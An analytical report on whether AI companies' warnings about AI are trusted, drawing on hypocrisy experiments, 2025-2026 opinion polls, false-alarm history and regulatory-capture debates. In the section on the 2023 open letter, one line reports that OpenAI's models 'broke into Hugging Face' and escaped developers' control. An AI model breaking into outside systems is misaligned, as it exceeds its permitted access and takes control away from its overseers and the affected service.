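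Money is an obvious reason to suspect bias. Christine Critchley's Australian study, *Public opinion and trust in scientists* (2008), found that people trusted publicly funded stem-cell scientists more than privately funded ones, whom they expected to be more self-interested. Caulfield's survey in Alberta also found that trust in university researchers fell if they took money from industry. But people can suspect bias and still trust an expert. The *Public Opinion Briefing* (2026) from the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE) describes interviews and focus groups in Britain in which people wanted to hear about research from the researchers themselves, "even while acknowledging the potential for bias". CaSE lobbies for research, so it probably welcomed this finding.

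### Speakers who do what they warn against

People often accuse climate scientists of hypocrisy for telling others to fly less. In 2016 Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber measured how much damage this does. They asked Americans to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher who advised the audience to fly less, use less energy at home and take public transport. In one version, an audience member asked about the researcher's home, and the researcher admitted to having a large house and a high energy bill. In another, the house was modest and the bill low.

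*Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019) repeated the experiment with 3,646 people. It scored the researcher's credibility from −1 to +1, based on how far participants agreed with six statements, such as "I doubt the researcher's credibility". The researcher with the low energy bill scored 0.51 on average and the one with the high bill 0.07, compared with 0.55 and 0.00 in the 2016 experiment.

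The difference is large, but the scale probably exaggerates it. One of its six statements was that the researcher's behaviour was consistent with their advice, and participants could hardly agree with that after the researcher had admitted the opposite. That statement could account for up to 0.33 of the 0.44 difference in the second experiment, if every participant moved from one extreme answer to the other.

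Participants' opinion of the researcher's proposals is a better test. In the 2019 study, he also recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. For most of the policies, support was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale if he had a high energy bill. For renewable energy, which was popular anyway, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A high energy bill therefore lowered his credibility by 22% of the length of the scale, but lowered support for his policies by only about 5%.

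A researcher who used to fly a lot or waste energy could regain credibility by cutting back, without giving up flying altogether. In a further experiment with 1,772 people, such a researcher was about as credible as one who had always lived modestly. Most participants in these studies were young and unusually liberal, and they reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what they did. But Attari and colleagues also cite a study by Kraft-Todd and colleagues in which advocates who had installed solar panels themselves persuaded far more people to install them than advocates who hadn't.

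An AI company that warns about AI seems more hypocritical than a climate scientist with a big house. The company is building the technology it warns about, and its owners are getting rich from it, whereas one house makes almost no difference to the climate and the scientist earns nothing from heating it. The company's conduct is also better evidence about its beliefs. People can reasonably wonder whether executives who expected a catastrophe would keep building the technology, but nobody infers much about global warming from one person's heating.

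People will overlook hypocrisy if they accept the excuse for it. Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* reports that participants minded a researcher's flights less than his energy use at home, although flying made up far more of his carbon footprint. Attari and colleagues suggest that many people excuse flying because they think the job requires it. Anthropic offers a similar excuse when it argues that careful companies have to build powerful AI before careless ones do. Listeners who accept that argument may see no contradiction in warning about AI while building it, but each new model is likely to hurt the company's credibility with those who reject it.

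### Whether extinction stories distract people

Some critics complain that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, such as deepfakes. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons, recruited between February and June 2024.

Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI causing a catastrophe, another's were about immediate harms, and the third's were about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

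Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms. In the first experiment, it raised their rating of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points, though the evidence for this was weaker in the third.

The best evidence of distraction came from the second experiment. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms, if they occurred, 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that a few striking results were likely to arise by chance. Once they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. In the third, larger experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction,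 which could easily be due to chance. Even after reading about existential harms, participants thought immediate ones were more likely.

This is good evidence against the idea that a few frightening stories make people forget about deepfakes. It can't show the effects of years of such stories. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the evidence also can't show what happens inside governments, and that talk of catastrophe could still influence which problems institutions fund and regulate. The paper cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

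Hoes and Gilardi varied the topics of the headlines but did not test different speakers, so their results can't show whether Sam Altman's warnings move people less than Geoffrey Hinton's. To find out, researchers would have to show people the same warning attributed to different people, and tell some participants that the speaker's company sells the technology.

### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

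Opinion polls measure what people think of AI and of the companies behind it, but they can't separate the warning from the speaker either. In the March poll by NBC News (2026), voters rated their feelings towards a list of public figures, groups and other terms from "very positive" to "very negative", and only 26% viewed AI positively. Fortune (2026) reports that 46% viewed it negatively, and that only the Democratic Party and Iran had worse net ratings. About a quarter of voters were therefore neutral or unsure. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 34% thought AI's benefits outweighed its costs, far fewer than thought the opposite.

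Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in which 38% said they were very concerned about AI and another 42% somewhat concerned. Only 35% were very or somewhat excited about it. Half of those who said they knew "a great deal" about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

Quinnipiac had asked some of the same questions in April 2025, and so had Gallup in its annual survey with Bentley University, so the answers can be compared over time. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which Semafor covered in late July, describes the change as the end of two years of improving attitudes.

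| Pollster | Answer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life | 44% | 55% |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac University | AI is likely to reduce job opportunities | 56% | 70% |
| Gallup | AI will reduce the number of US jobs over ten years | 73% | 79% |
| Gallup | I trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 31% | 27% |
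| Quinnipiac University | Businesses are not transparent enough about their use of AI | about the same | 76% |

Gallup and Quinnipiac report different figures for harm partly because Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did. Some of the rise in Quinnipiac's figure came from people making up their minds. The share who gave no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share who expected more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%.

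Gallup and Quinnipiac asked about businesses that use AI, including any shop or bank with a chatbot, not specifically about the companies that make it. Anthropic (2026) asked about AI companies directly in the first of its planned Public Record surveys, for which YouGov polled 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The federal government got 20%, and independent experts got 43%.

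The Walster experiment gives people a reason to believe this result, since a company gains little by announcing that hardly anyone trusts its industry. Anthropic did use the survey to support its policy proposals, as 71% of respondents wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI. But YouGov collected the answers, and other pollsters also found low trust.

The survey also gave respondents a list of 20 possible harms and asked how worried they were about those that concerned them. Job loss came first, with 64% at least somewhat worried, followed by people becoming unable to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). For each of the other 17 harms, including AI "going rogue", most people said they were not worried, though at least a quarter had some concern. People worried more about criminals or governments misusing AI than about AI escaping human control.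 Far more of them share Amodei's concern about jobs than his concern about losing control of AI.

### Musk's warnings

Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) comes closest to measuring how people react to a warning from a company head. Between 23 March and 3 April, 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers to open questions. One question was "Do you trust Elon Musk to manage the risks posed by AI?" It included a warning from Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, that AI is "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and a much greater danger than nuclear warheads.

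Many respondents took the warning seriously, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risk. Several remarked, without prompting, that he was warning about AI while building it. The same kind of contradiction hurt the credibility of the climate researcher in Attari's study. A sizeable minority thought Musk's intelligence and record made him better placed than most people to handle the danger.

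Reactions to Musk are a poor guide to how people respond to other company heads, because people already have strong feelings about him. When Slingshot asked about his ownership of xAI's chatbot, Grok, the answers depended more on what people thought of Musk than on the product. Most respondents knew too little about the AI companies to tell them apart, so a typical listener may not know whether a warning comes from a company with a good or bad safety record.

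Another question described an unnamed "AI executive" who had told CBS's *60 Minutes* that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and 48% of respondents reacted with fear or firm opposition to AI replacing workers. They apparently took the forecast seriously despite the executive's job. But Slingshot did not show a separate group the same forecast attributed to an economist, so it is unclear whether the job title made any difference.

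### Believing the danger and distrusting the company

These results suggest that a company can lose credibility while belief in the danger it describes grows. Gallup's figures fit this pattern best. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose by 8 percentage points, and the share who trusted businesses with it fell by 4. Both changes were larger among adults under 30, for whom the share who saw more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% and the share with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29% to 41%.

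Expectations of harm and distrust of businesses do not always rise together, though. In Quinnipiac's polls, expectations of harm rose by 11 points while complaints about businesses' transparency hardly changed, perhaps because about three-quarters of people were already complaining. In Gallup's surveys, the share of people who saw more harm than good was about the same in 2026 as in 2023 (40%), but trust in businesses was somewhat higher.

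These pollsters asked whether people trust AI companies to make decisions, use AI responsibly or manage its risks, not whether people believe what the companies say about the dangers. Somebody who believes Amodei's warnings has good reason to answer "no" to all three questions, because Amodei describes an industry racing to build something that could go terribly wrong. So the finding that only 15% of people trust AI companies could mean that people think the warnings are hype, or that they believe them.

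Belief in a danger may also outlast doubts about the person who warned of it. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave people articles from sources they trusted or distrusted. At first, the articles from distrusted sources changed fewer opinions. Some weeks later, people had begun to separate what they had read from its source, and more of them agreed with the distrusted articles than had at first. Later researchers could reproduce this "sleeper effect" only under certain conditions. Still, someone who dismisses an extinction warning as marketing may be uneasy about AI months later without remembering why.

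If people believe the danger but distrust the companies, the companies will have the most trouble when they try to reassure the public. People expect a company to say its new model is safe because saying so serves its interests, so the claim may earn little credit, like the candidate's when he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear.

### Why the polls cannot show that hype is responsible

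Polls alone can't establish that years of exaggerated promises and warnings have made Americans afraid of AI and suspicious of its makers, because everyone polled lived through the same years. There is no comparison group of Americans who used the same products and read the same news about layoffs but never heard a company head talk about doom.

Public worry about AI may have many causes other than these warnings. Quinnipiac found that 65% of adults opposed building an AI data centre in their community, and 72% of those opponents gave electricity costs as a reason. Slingshot's respondents reacted more strongly to Grok's sexualized images of women and children than to any other subject Slingshot raised. Someone who has lost work to a chatbot can worry about jobs without hearing a warning from Amodei.

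It is also unclear whether using AI makes people less worried about it. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who did not use it at all. But between Quinnipiac's two polls, concern about jobs rose along with the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic, which went from 37% to 51%. People who already liked technology were probably the first to use AI, so their lower concern may be a poor guide to how everyone else will feel.

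The timing of the polls doesn't show a simple link between warnings and public concern either. Gallup found less concern about harm in 2025 than in 2023, although companies kept issuing warnings throughout. Most of the 2026 polls also came before the year's most prominent warnings. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 5,119 adults in the third week of February. NBC's pollsters finished on 3 March, Quinnipiac's on 23 March and Slingshot's on 3 April. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos later in April, and Coxon resigned in September, so these polls cannot have measured the reaction to Coxon's warning. Pollsters could learn more about the effect of the next such warning by questioning the same people before and after it, and comparing those who heard about it with those who did not.

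## What happens to trust when predicted harm does not come

Surveying people just before and after a warning would show their immediate reaction, but their trust may change more over the following years if the harm does not come. Researchers use the terms "false alarm effect" and "cry wolf effect" for people responding less to a warning because no harm followed earlier ones. The second name comes from Aesop's fable, in which a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms about a wolf that nobody helps him when a real one attacks the flock. The best evidence for the effect comes from weather forecasting, where warnings are frequent and people soon learn whether they were right.

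### Tornadoes and icy roads

Most American tornado warnings are false alarms, but the proportion varies from place to place. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used this variation to study tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the proportion of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado's expected death toll was 12% to 29% higher and its expected number of injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal. Earlier researchers had found little evidence of this effect.

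Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe whether people took shelter, so places with many false alarms may have been more dangerous for reasons not included in their model. In their results, false alarms led to about as many deaths as longer notice prevented, so forecasters could not reduce casualties by issuing fewer warnings, which would mean fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes.

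*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested the cry wolf effect in a laboratory. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights, 18 of them freezing. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting made sense whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. Each night a computer program advised the students whether to salt. For some students it recommended salting once the chance of frost reached 10%, which produced many false alarms, and for others only at 20%, 30% or 40%. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the fullest account of the method.

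| Chance of frost at which the program advised salt | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Frosts it missed | Average trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students said they trusted a frost-warning program most when it gave the fewest false alarms, but they also ignored its advice at those times, probably because it was missing most of the frosts. What people tell pollsters about trust may therefore be a poor guide to what they will do.

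Raising the threshold for giving advice from 20% to 30% had no significant effect on students who saw only the advice. Telling students the probability of frost worked better. At the 20% threshold, it raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the average expected loss from about $1,050 a night to $991. The lowest possible loss was $920. The students were playing for small prizes, and the proportion of false alarms varied only from 53% to 68%. They also learned the outcome after every decision, whereas someone who hears a warning about AI may wait decades.

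Outside the laboratory, people sometimes forgive false alarms. LeClerc cites a study of hurricanes in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would evacuate again. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that observers later judged the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière volcano justified, although the feared disaster never came. Officials who failed to warn people before the deadly eruption of Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia faced criticism for years.

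### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976, a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic spread among more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. David Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), proposed vaccinating the whole country. He argued in a memo that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford announced the campaign in March.

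Health workers vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, but nobody found the virus outside Fort Dix. Some vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Early figures suggested it was about seven times as common among vaccinated people as among others, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. Officials stopped the campaign in December, and the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer in February.

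Califano also commissioned a study of what had gone wrong. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *Reflections*, quoted a television science reporter who said the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists regarded as above suspicion. They predicted that people would accuse the CDC of crying "wolf" the next time it proposed something new in preventive medicine. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals* describes a lasting loss of public confidence and an effect on people's willingness to seek vaccines, but relies on personal and historical accounts. Nobody can say how much of the damage came from the pandemic's failure to arrive and how much from the vaccine's side effects. Newspapers also reported the cost as $1.9 billion when the budget was $137 million.

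Sencer defended himself thirty years later. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, he and Millar (2006) wrote that health officials should overreact rather than underreact when lives are at stake. Officials in 1976 had to decide quickly because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilized eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters. But Neustadt and Fineberg had argued in 1978 that only the manufacturing was urgent, and that the government could have made the vaccine and waited for a second outbreak before vaccinating anyone. Sencer and Millar feared that the disease would then have spread faster than people could be vaccinated, though they conceded that the decision deserved serious debate.

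The stronger criticism is about how Sencer presented the danger. He called a pandemic a strong possibility, refused to give a probability and would not separate the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to use it. When the summer passed without another case, nothing he had told Ford would justify changing course. Fineberg later told WNYC Studios that health officials are in a "damned if you do, damned if you don't" position, but that their long-term credibility also matters. The 2009 influenza pandemic was real but milder than expected, and it still led to what *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* calls a crisis of public trust.

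### The year-2000 bug

A warning can also look mistaken because people heeded it. Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might confuse 2000 with 1900. By the late 1990s many experts expected widespread failures on 1 January 2000. Americans spent about $100 billion on repairs and preparations, and almost nothing serious happened.

In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged that Y2K spending had been necessary. It listed hundreds of faults, including delayed Medicare payments and trouble with a spy satellite system, and suspected that companies had quietly fixed many more. But it said it was surprised by how little had gone wrong abroad. Experts had projected that 2% to 3% of the chips built into machinery would fail, but testing late in 1999 put the figure at about 0.001%.

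The economist John Quiggin doubted the Y2K danger in newspaper columns before 2000, and in *The Y2K scare* (2004) he argued that most of the money spent on preventing it was wasted. His best evidence was that countries in eastern Europe had done very little and suffered no more than anyone else. He also pointed out that the consultancy Gartner had expected about a third of the failures in 1999, when many organizations began their 2000 financial year. No critical system failed that year, so organizations could have saved money by waiting to see what broke.

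The comparison between countries is less reliable than it seems. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* explains that the £1.6 million sceptics often cited as the Italian government's total spending was just the running cost of a coordinating body. Late starters also copied repairs that others had already worked out. Some of the faults were dangerous. Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte Consulting's international work on the problem, wrote in Gulf Times that engineers found errors in the computers controlling factories and oil platforms, and one that would have stopped Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile from firing. Thomas earned money from the scare, but that does not make the missile fault any less real. Most likely, the warning was right about some systems and people spent far too much on the rest.

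In one survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers, 63% thought the Y2K problem had been mostly hype. Gresham College's *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) describes a widespread belief that greedy consultants invented the problem. Critics now make much the same accusation against AI companies.

### The 47% estimate

The best-known warning about AI and jobs began as a more modest claim. In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, asked which American occupations computers might be able to take over. With other researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine features of the work, such as the manual dexterity, originality or persuasion required, and applied the model to 702 occupations. The occupations it gave a more than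 70% probability of being automatable employed 47% of American workers.

Frey and Osborne wrote that the jobs they classed as vulnerable might become automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", since that would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance. People who repeated their figure often dropped these qualifications and said that half of all jobs would disappear within twenty years. This turned a measure of how many jobs were vulnerable into a forecast for 2033. Audétat remembers visiting a school in 2017, where a boy of about 16 said that what he was learning would be "useless tomorrow" and that machines would leave him without a job.

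American employers had about 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2023 than in 2013. That growth makes the popular version of Frey and Osborne's estimate look very unlikely, but it does not test the estimate itself.

Later researchers got very different numbers, partly because they asked different questions. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks individual workers do, since people with the same job title may do quite different work. They put 9% of jobs at high risk across 21 rich countries. A 2018 study for the OECD put the figure at 14%. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania estimated that about 19% of American workers could do at least half their tasks in half the time with language models. Those workers may lose their jobs or just get more done.

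The 2013 model also underestimated the chance of automation for some jobs. It put writers and application software developers at only about 4%, and these are now among the jobs where AI does the most work. Anthropic still employs engineers, but Claude writes most of their code.

### The letter of March 2023

The open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023 asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* quotes two of the four questions in which the letter set out its main fears. By late 2026 the answers were mixed:

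- Would machines flood people's information channels with propaganda and untruth? Partly. Fake images, voices and articles are now cheap and common, and propagandists use them. But when OpenAI reported in 2024 on five covert influence campaigns that had used its models, it found that AI had not won them much larger audiences.
- Would AI automate away all the jobs? No. The clearest early sign of harm is among beginners. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones.
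- Would people develop "nonhuman minds" that might outnumber, outsmart and replace them? AI now outperforms most people at many intellectual tasks, including proving theorems, but it has not replaced humanity. Whether it has a mind is a question that no benchmark can answer.
- Would humanity lose control of its civilization? No, though developers have lost control of particular systems for a time, as OpenAI did when its models broke into Hugging Face.

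The letter's most extreme fears have not come true, but several of the milder ones have come closer to happening. In 2023, New Lines Magazine saw little evidence that AI systems were approaching nonhuman minds "or even that they ever could", and found it hard to imagine AI replacing human programmers any time soon. AI has since taken over some of programmers' work, but the forecast has held up better for their jobs.

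### The charge of crying wolf

In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published by the British campaign Pull the Plug on 8 October 2026, Jones (2026) listed years of warnings about lost jobs, imminent dangers and loss of control, and concluded that "None of that has come to pass." He also listed failed promises, such as Bill Gates's 2004 forecast that spam would be gone in two years. Jones still believes that rogue AI could build biological weapons or attack vital infrastructure, and he worries that exaggerated talk of extinction makes it harder for people to take those dangers seriously.

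Some AI warnings have been false alarms. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were misplaced. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously be better at the job within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021, and they still need them now.

But the dates given in several of the warnings Jones has in mind have not yet passed. Dario Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs runs to 2030. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade and Evan Hubinger of the next ten years, both only weeks before Jones wrote. There is also little sign yet that the public has stopped listening, since Americans' expectations of harm from AI rose between 2025 and 2026.

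People who dismissed AI have also made confident mistakes. After a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years for one to beat humans at Go, but it took nineteen. In January 2022, Yann LeCun said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By the following year, OpenAI's models could answer such questions. In 2021, forecasters commissioned by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt expected the best score on a test of competition mathematics to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%.

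These examples mean that a listener who discounts Hinton for his mistake about radiologists should also discount LeCun for his mistake about tables. They don't show that the warnings are right, and anyone could list sceptics who were right about driverless cars.

### Keeping score

Lists of mistakes are a poor way to compare forecasters, because a forecaster who gives a disaster a 10% chance expects it not to happen. Suppose one forecaster says 10% and another says 0.1%, and a listener begins by thinking them equally likely to have the right figure. If the disaster does not happen, the first gave that outcome a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.999. The likelihood ratio is:

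0.9 ÷ 0.999 ≈ 0.90

The odds in favour of the first forecaster therefore fall by only a tenth, from 1 to 0.90. After ten independent cases without a disaster, they fall to 0.90 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. The listener should now favour the second forecaster, but still give the first about a 26% chance of being right.

If a disaster does happen, the ratio is 10% divided by 0.1%, or 100, and it would take about 44 quiet cases to cancel that out. A forecaster who had said 90% would lose credibility much faster, since one quiet case would cut the odds in his favour to about a tenth of what they were.

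Predictions count as separate tests only if they are independent. If ten people warn of the same disaster in 2027, their predictions together provide one test. Predictions with long deadlines also take longer to test. If someone in March 2023 gave extinction a 10% chance within a decade, spread evenly over the years, then surviving to late 2026 would reduce the odds that they were right, rather than a sceptic who gave it no chance, by only about 4%.

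If a warning has no date, listeners can't work out how much a year without harm should lower their trust in it. Suppose someone says that AI will one day cause a catastrophe, and 2026 passes without one. Listeners need to know how likely the speaker thought a quiet 2026 was, and the speaker never said. If the speaker expected the catastrophe to come later, the quiet year is no evidence against the warning. The same is true every year, so the warning can never be proved wrong, even though it could still come true. Saying that AI "could" cause a catastrophe is also hard to test, because the word fits a probability of 0.1% as well as one of 90%.

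Warnings meant to prompt action also need to state a condition. "Computers will fail on 1 January 2000" gave a date, but the people who said it meant "unless we repair them". Once programmers had made the repairs, a quiet New Year could not refute the warning. To make it testable, the experts would have had to say what they expected with and without repairs, and then look at places that had made none. The March 2023 letter gave no probability, no date and no forecast of what would happen if the labs ignored it, which they did. Neustadt and Fineberg, borrowing an idea from one of Sencer's advisers, suggested that officials who dislike giving numbers could instead say in advance what evidence would make them change course, and what they would then do.

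Claims that AI will never do something can be proven wrong but never confirmed, which is one reason it is easy to collect failed dismissals of AI. Warnings of extinction can't be confirmed either, because nobody would be left to record that they were right.

Forecasters can still build a track record on questions that resolve sooner. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists gave it 8.6%, and generalists with excellent forecasting records gave it 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, which should shift a listener's odds almost fourfold towards the specialists. The same two groups had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3% and 0.38% respectively. But across all the tournament's questions that had resolved by 2025, people who thought extinction more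 likely were no more accurate than those who thought it less likely.

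## How policymakers treat warnings they suspect of self-interest

Legislators can't wait decades to learn whether a forecaster was right, so many judge a warning by who would gain from the law the speaker wants. When a company warns of a danger and also proposes the rules to prevent it, legislators often suspect regulatory capture, in which companies turn the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage.

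### How a safety rule can protect the companies it restrains

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and benefit from it. One reason is that complying with a rule often costs a small company about as much as a large one. Suppose a law requires tests and paperwork that cost $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue, while a startup with $10 million would spend half. The large company may still benefit if the cost drives the startup out of business.

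A licence can keep newcomers out altogether. Until 1978 American airlines needed federal permission to fly between states. From 1950 to 1974 the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled services, and it approved none.

Established companies know more about their technology than officials do, so officials ask for their advice and may come to treat one company's practices as the natural standard. The resulting rules can be too hard for rivals to meet, or so weak that they barely restrain anyone.

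Regulatory capture is possible even when the danger is real. In 2007 Mattel recalled millions of toys, many of them because of lead paint, and Congress responded by requiring independent laboratories to test children's products. Small toymakers complained that they could not afford the tests. But the law let manufacturers use their own laboratories if the regulator approved, and in 2009 the regulator approved several of Mattel's. The law therefore gave an advantage to a company whose recalls had helped prompt it.

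Almost any rule helps somebody, so a company's support for one is not enough to show regulatory capture. Suspicion is more reasonable if the company wants an exemption for itself, a licence that it could easily get and others could not, or protection from lawsuits in return for complying. A threshold that binds only the largest firms is evidence against capture. If a law cost each company $5 million to comply with and exempted those with less than $500 million in revenue, no company would spend more than 1% of its revenue on compliance. A company that already did what the law requires would still have an advantage over large rivals that didn't, because it would spend less to comply.

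### Altman asks for licences

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong, it could go "quite wrong". He proposed safety standards, independent audits and a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them. Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman, also wanted an agency, but warned that it might burden small companies while doing little about big ones.

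Altman's licensing proposal fits the theory of regulatory capture, because OpenAI had the best-known model in the world and would probably have got a licence easily. But he also asked senators not to burden smaller companies and open-source developers, and a high enough licensing threshold would have exempted them.

OpenAI's response to actual rules is more informative. In June 2023, TIME reported that the company had lobbied European officials in 2022, arguing that a general-purpose system like GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk and so should not face the AI Act's strictest requirements. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

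If Altman wanted licences to shut out rivals, he abandoned the plan just as they were catching up. A cynic could reply that licences were no longer useful by then, because Google and Anthropic would have qualified too. He may also have changed his mind, or adjusted to a government that disliked regulation. The record better fits a simpler suspicion, that OpenAI found it easier to favour regulation in general than to accept a particular rule.

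### Vance and Sacks make the accusation

As a senator, JD Vance complained at a hearing in July 2024 that the heads of large technology companies talked about terrible dangers and urged Congress to regulate quickly, and he worried that the resulting rules would favour those companies. He repeated the argument as vice president at an international summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, saying that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

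Vance gave a reasonable example of how rules can hurt small firms when he complained about the cost of complying with the European Union's data protection law. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that just after the law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated. But that privacy law applies to firms of almost every size, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a safety law that applies to a handful of companies.

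In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described his fear of the systems the company was building.

Dario Amodei replied a week later, pointing out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. He added that Anthropic sold its models to tens of thousands of startups and would gain nothing by harming them. The first point is a strong answer to what Sacks wrote, but the second is weaker because most of the startups that buy Claude are not potential competitors.

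Sacks could have made a better case by pointing out that Anthropic already published a safety framework of the kind SB 53 requires, so the law required little new work from it and may have required more from some of its rivals. But those rivals would be companies like Meta and xAI, which hardly need protection from Anthropic. Sacks also had an interest of his own, as a venture capitalist whose firm invests in startups.

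### What the companies lobbied for

Federal lobbying records show how much companies spend and which bills and subjects they lobby on, but companies need not disclose which side they took. In 2024 OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000, while Meta, whose leaders have mostly played down the danger of AI, reported about $24 million. Companies' letters and public statements about particular bills are better evidence of their positions.

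The first big test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and they could have been sued if their carelessness caused a catastrophe. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, including limits on the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of those changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain.

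Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That limit was also the strongest evidence against a charge of regulatory capture, because it protected startups.

| Measure | Whom it would bind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Opposed it | Asked for weaker enforcement, then gave cautious support |
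| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws (2025) | State governments | Had asked for federal relief from state laws | Opposed it |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue | Asked the state to accept federal or European commitments instead | Endorsed it |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Much the same companies as SB 53, in its final form | Welcomed the final version | Clark criticized an early version; the company welcomed the final one |

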